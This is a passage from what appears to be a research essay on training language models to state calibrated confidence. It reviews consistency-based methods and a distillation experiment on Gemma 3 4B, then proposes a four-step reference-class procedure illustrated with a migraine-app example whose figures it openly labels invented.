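Distance may be only part of the explanation. Arithmetic difficulty follows simple rules, such as larger numbers being harder, so a model can predict its accuracy on a new kind of sum, but no such rule determines whether it knows a particular fact about eye disease. The arithmetic test was both closer to its training questions and more regular than the other tests, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

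Under either explanation, the errors that go undetected are the confident ones. A model that learned a popular myth from many web pages may favour it as strongly as it would a true answer, so you can't distinguish the two by how consistently it answers. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B was often highly confident when it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

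Consistency is still useful, because answers a model gives consistently are usually right, and variation in its answers can warn users of a possible mistake. But detecting a mistake the model makes consistently requires outside information, such as a document, a calculation or a record of the model's past errors on similar questions. This limitation may also affect how well the scoring-rule reward transfers to new subjects, though Damani and colleagues didn't test whether their model's confidence followed consistency there.

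Yax and colleagues studied only small models that answered without reasoning. A model that checks its answer step by step could catch some errors it would otherwise make with full confidence.

### A training set with no doubtful examples

Confidence training can also fail for a simpler reason. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B, another small model, to state in a single response the confidence that would otherwise take ten attempts to measure. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. For each question, Cacioli converted the number of right answers into a confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten, and trained the model to state that figure with its most common answer.

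The registered plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn to repeat mistakes. Training lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.55 to 0.51 and the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The project should have stopped there under the rules Cacioli had set in advance.

The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Most of the remaining targets were 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. In a second experiment, outside the registered plan, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. A control with the targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.50, so the model had learned more than a format.

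Even then, the model used only two levels of confidence. It was right on 77% of the answers it gave 95% confidence and on 22% of those it gave 5%, so both confidence levels were too extreme. Accuracy again fell to about 50%. It fell just as far when all the training answers were correct, so learning from wrong answers can't be the only cause.

Cacioli compares the trained model's AUROC of 0.77 with 0.999 for the ten attempts and concludes that about a quarter of the signal was lost. The comparison is unfair because the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten answers were right, which requires an answer key. A user who sees the ten answers can only count how many agree.

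On MMLU, which was not used in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. Accuracy on that test rose from 54% to 77%, and training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to explain so large a gain. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format, which may have helped it or affected the scoring. Cacioli says the result needs replication.

### A procedure for writing a claim

All these methods need questions with known answers. Trivia and exam questions have them, but for most new scientific findings nobody yet knows the answer, so the training can't reward the right level of confidence directly. A system could instead construct its confidence at the time of writing:

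1. Name the group of comparable cases.
2. Look up how often the outcome occurred in that group, and in how many cases.
3. Adjust for what is known about this case.
4. Write the claim with its scope and its support.

Suppose someone asks whether a new phone app prevents migraines. The only evidence is a trial of 80 adults with frequent migraines, in which app users had fewer attacks over three months. The figures in this example are invented.

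The system chooses "positive findings from a single small trial of a migraine treatment" as the reference class. A database lists 200 such findings that researchers later tested in larger trials. Those trials confirmed 60 of the findings, so the base rate is 30%.

The app's trial was preregistered, and few participants dropped out. In the database, 36 of the 60 findings that held up came from trials like this (60%), as did 42 of the 140 that didn't (30%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6/0.3 = 2, and the adjusted probability is

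$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 46\%$$

This is the same as moving to the narrower class of well-run trials, in which 36 of 78 findings held up. If the system had started with that class, it would have to skip the adjustment to avoid counting the trial's quality twice.

The estimate is more precise when it rests on more cases. With 60 successes in 200, the base rate has a standard error of about 3 points, which puts the adjusted figure between 43% and 50%. With 6 successes in 20, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the range would be 33% to 57%. Neither range accounts for the possibility that the system chose the wrong class or likelihood ratio.

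The system could then write: "In one trial of 80 adults with frequent migraines, people who used the app had fewer attacks over three months. Based on 200 similar findings, a larger trial has a little under a 50% chance of confirming this." An ordinary summary might say only that the app reduces migraines.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly in other settings:

| Step | Closest test | Result |
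|---|---|---|
| Name the class | Sun and colleagues gave models lists of past cases | The models seemed to prefer classes that were too narrow for reliable frequencies |
| Find the frequency | Hobor and colleagues asked for survey statistics | Most 95% ranges missed the true figure, and web search didn't help overall |
| Adjust for the case | Shao and colleagues supplied every number needed | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost always exact, but much less so with verbal descriptions |
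| Write scope and support | Singha Roy and colleagues supplied full documents and instructions | The share of overstated conclusions fell by more than half |

SuffiCE is also relevant to the third step, since it trains confidence to change with the evidence about a case. But that confidence is an estimate of whether the model will answer correctly, not of whether a treatment works. For example, a model could be rightly certain that the evidence for a treatment is weak.

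The second step is probably the main practical obstacle. The calculation is easy with a database of 200 findings and their later results, but many kinds of claim have no such database. A system that supplied the missing data from memory would reintroduce the errors the procedure is meant to avoid, and the calculation would make them look precise.

None of the experiments described here combined all four steps. The closest used a forecasting prompt that instructed models to start from a historical frequency and then adjust. This helped slightly at best, but those models couldn't look anything up. A proper test could use small trials whose larger follow-ups were published after a model's training data ended. Researchers could have the model estimate the chance that the follow-up would confirm each finding, with and without each step, and compare the Brier scores. The follow-up results would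 also provide the known answers that a scoring-rule reward requires.
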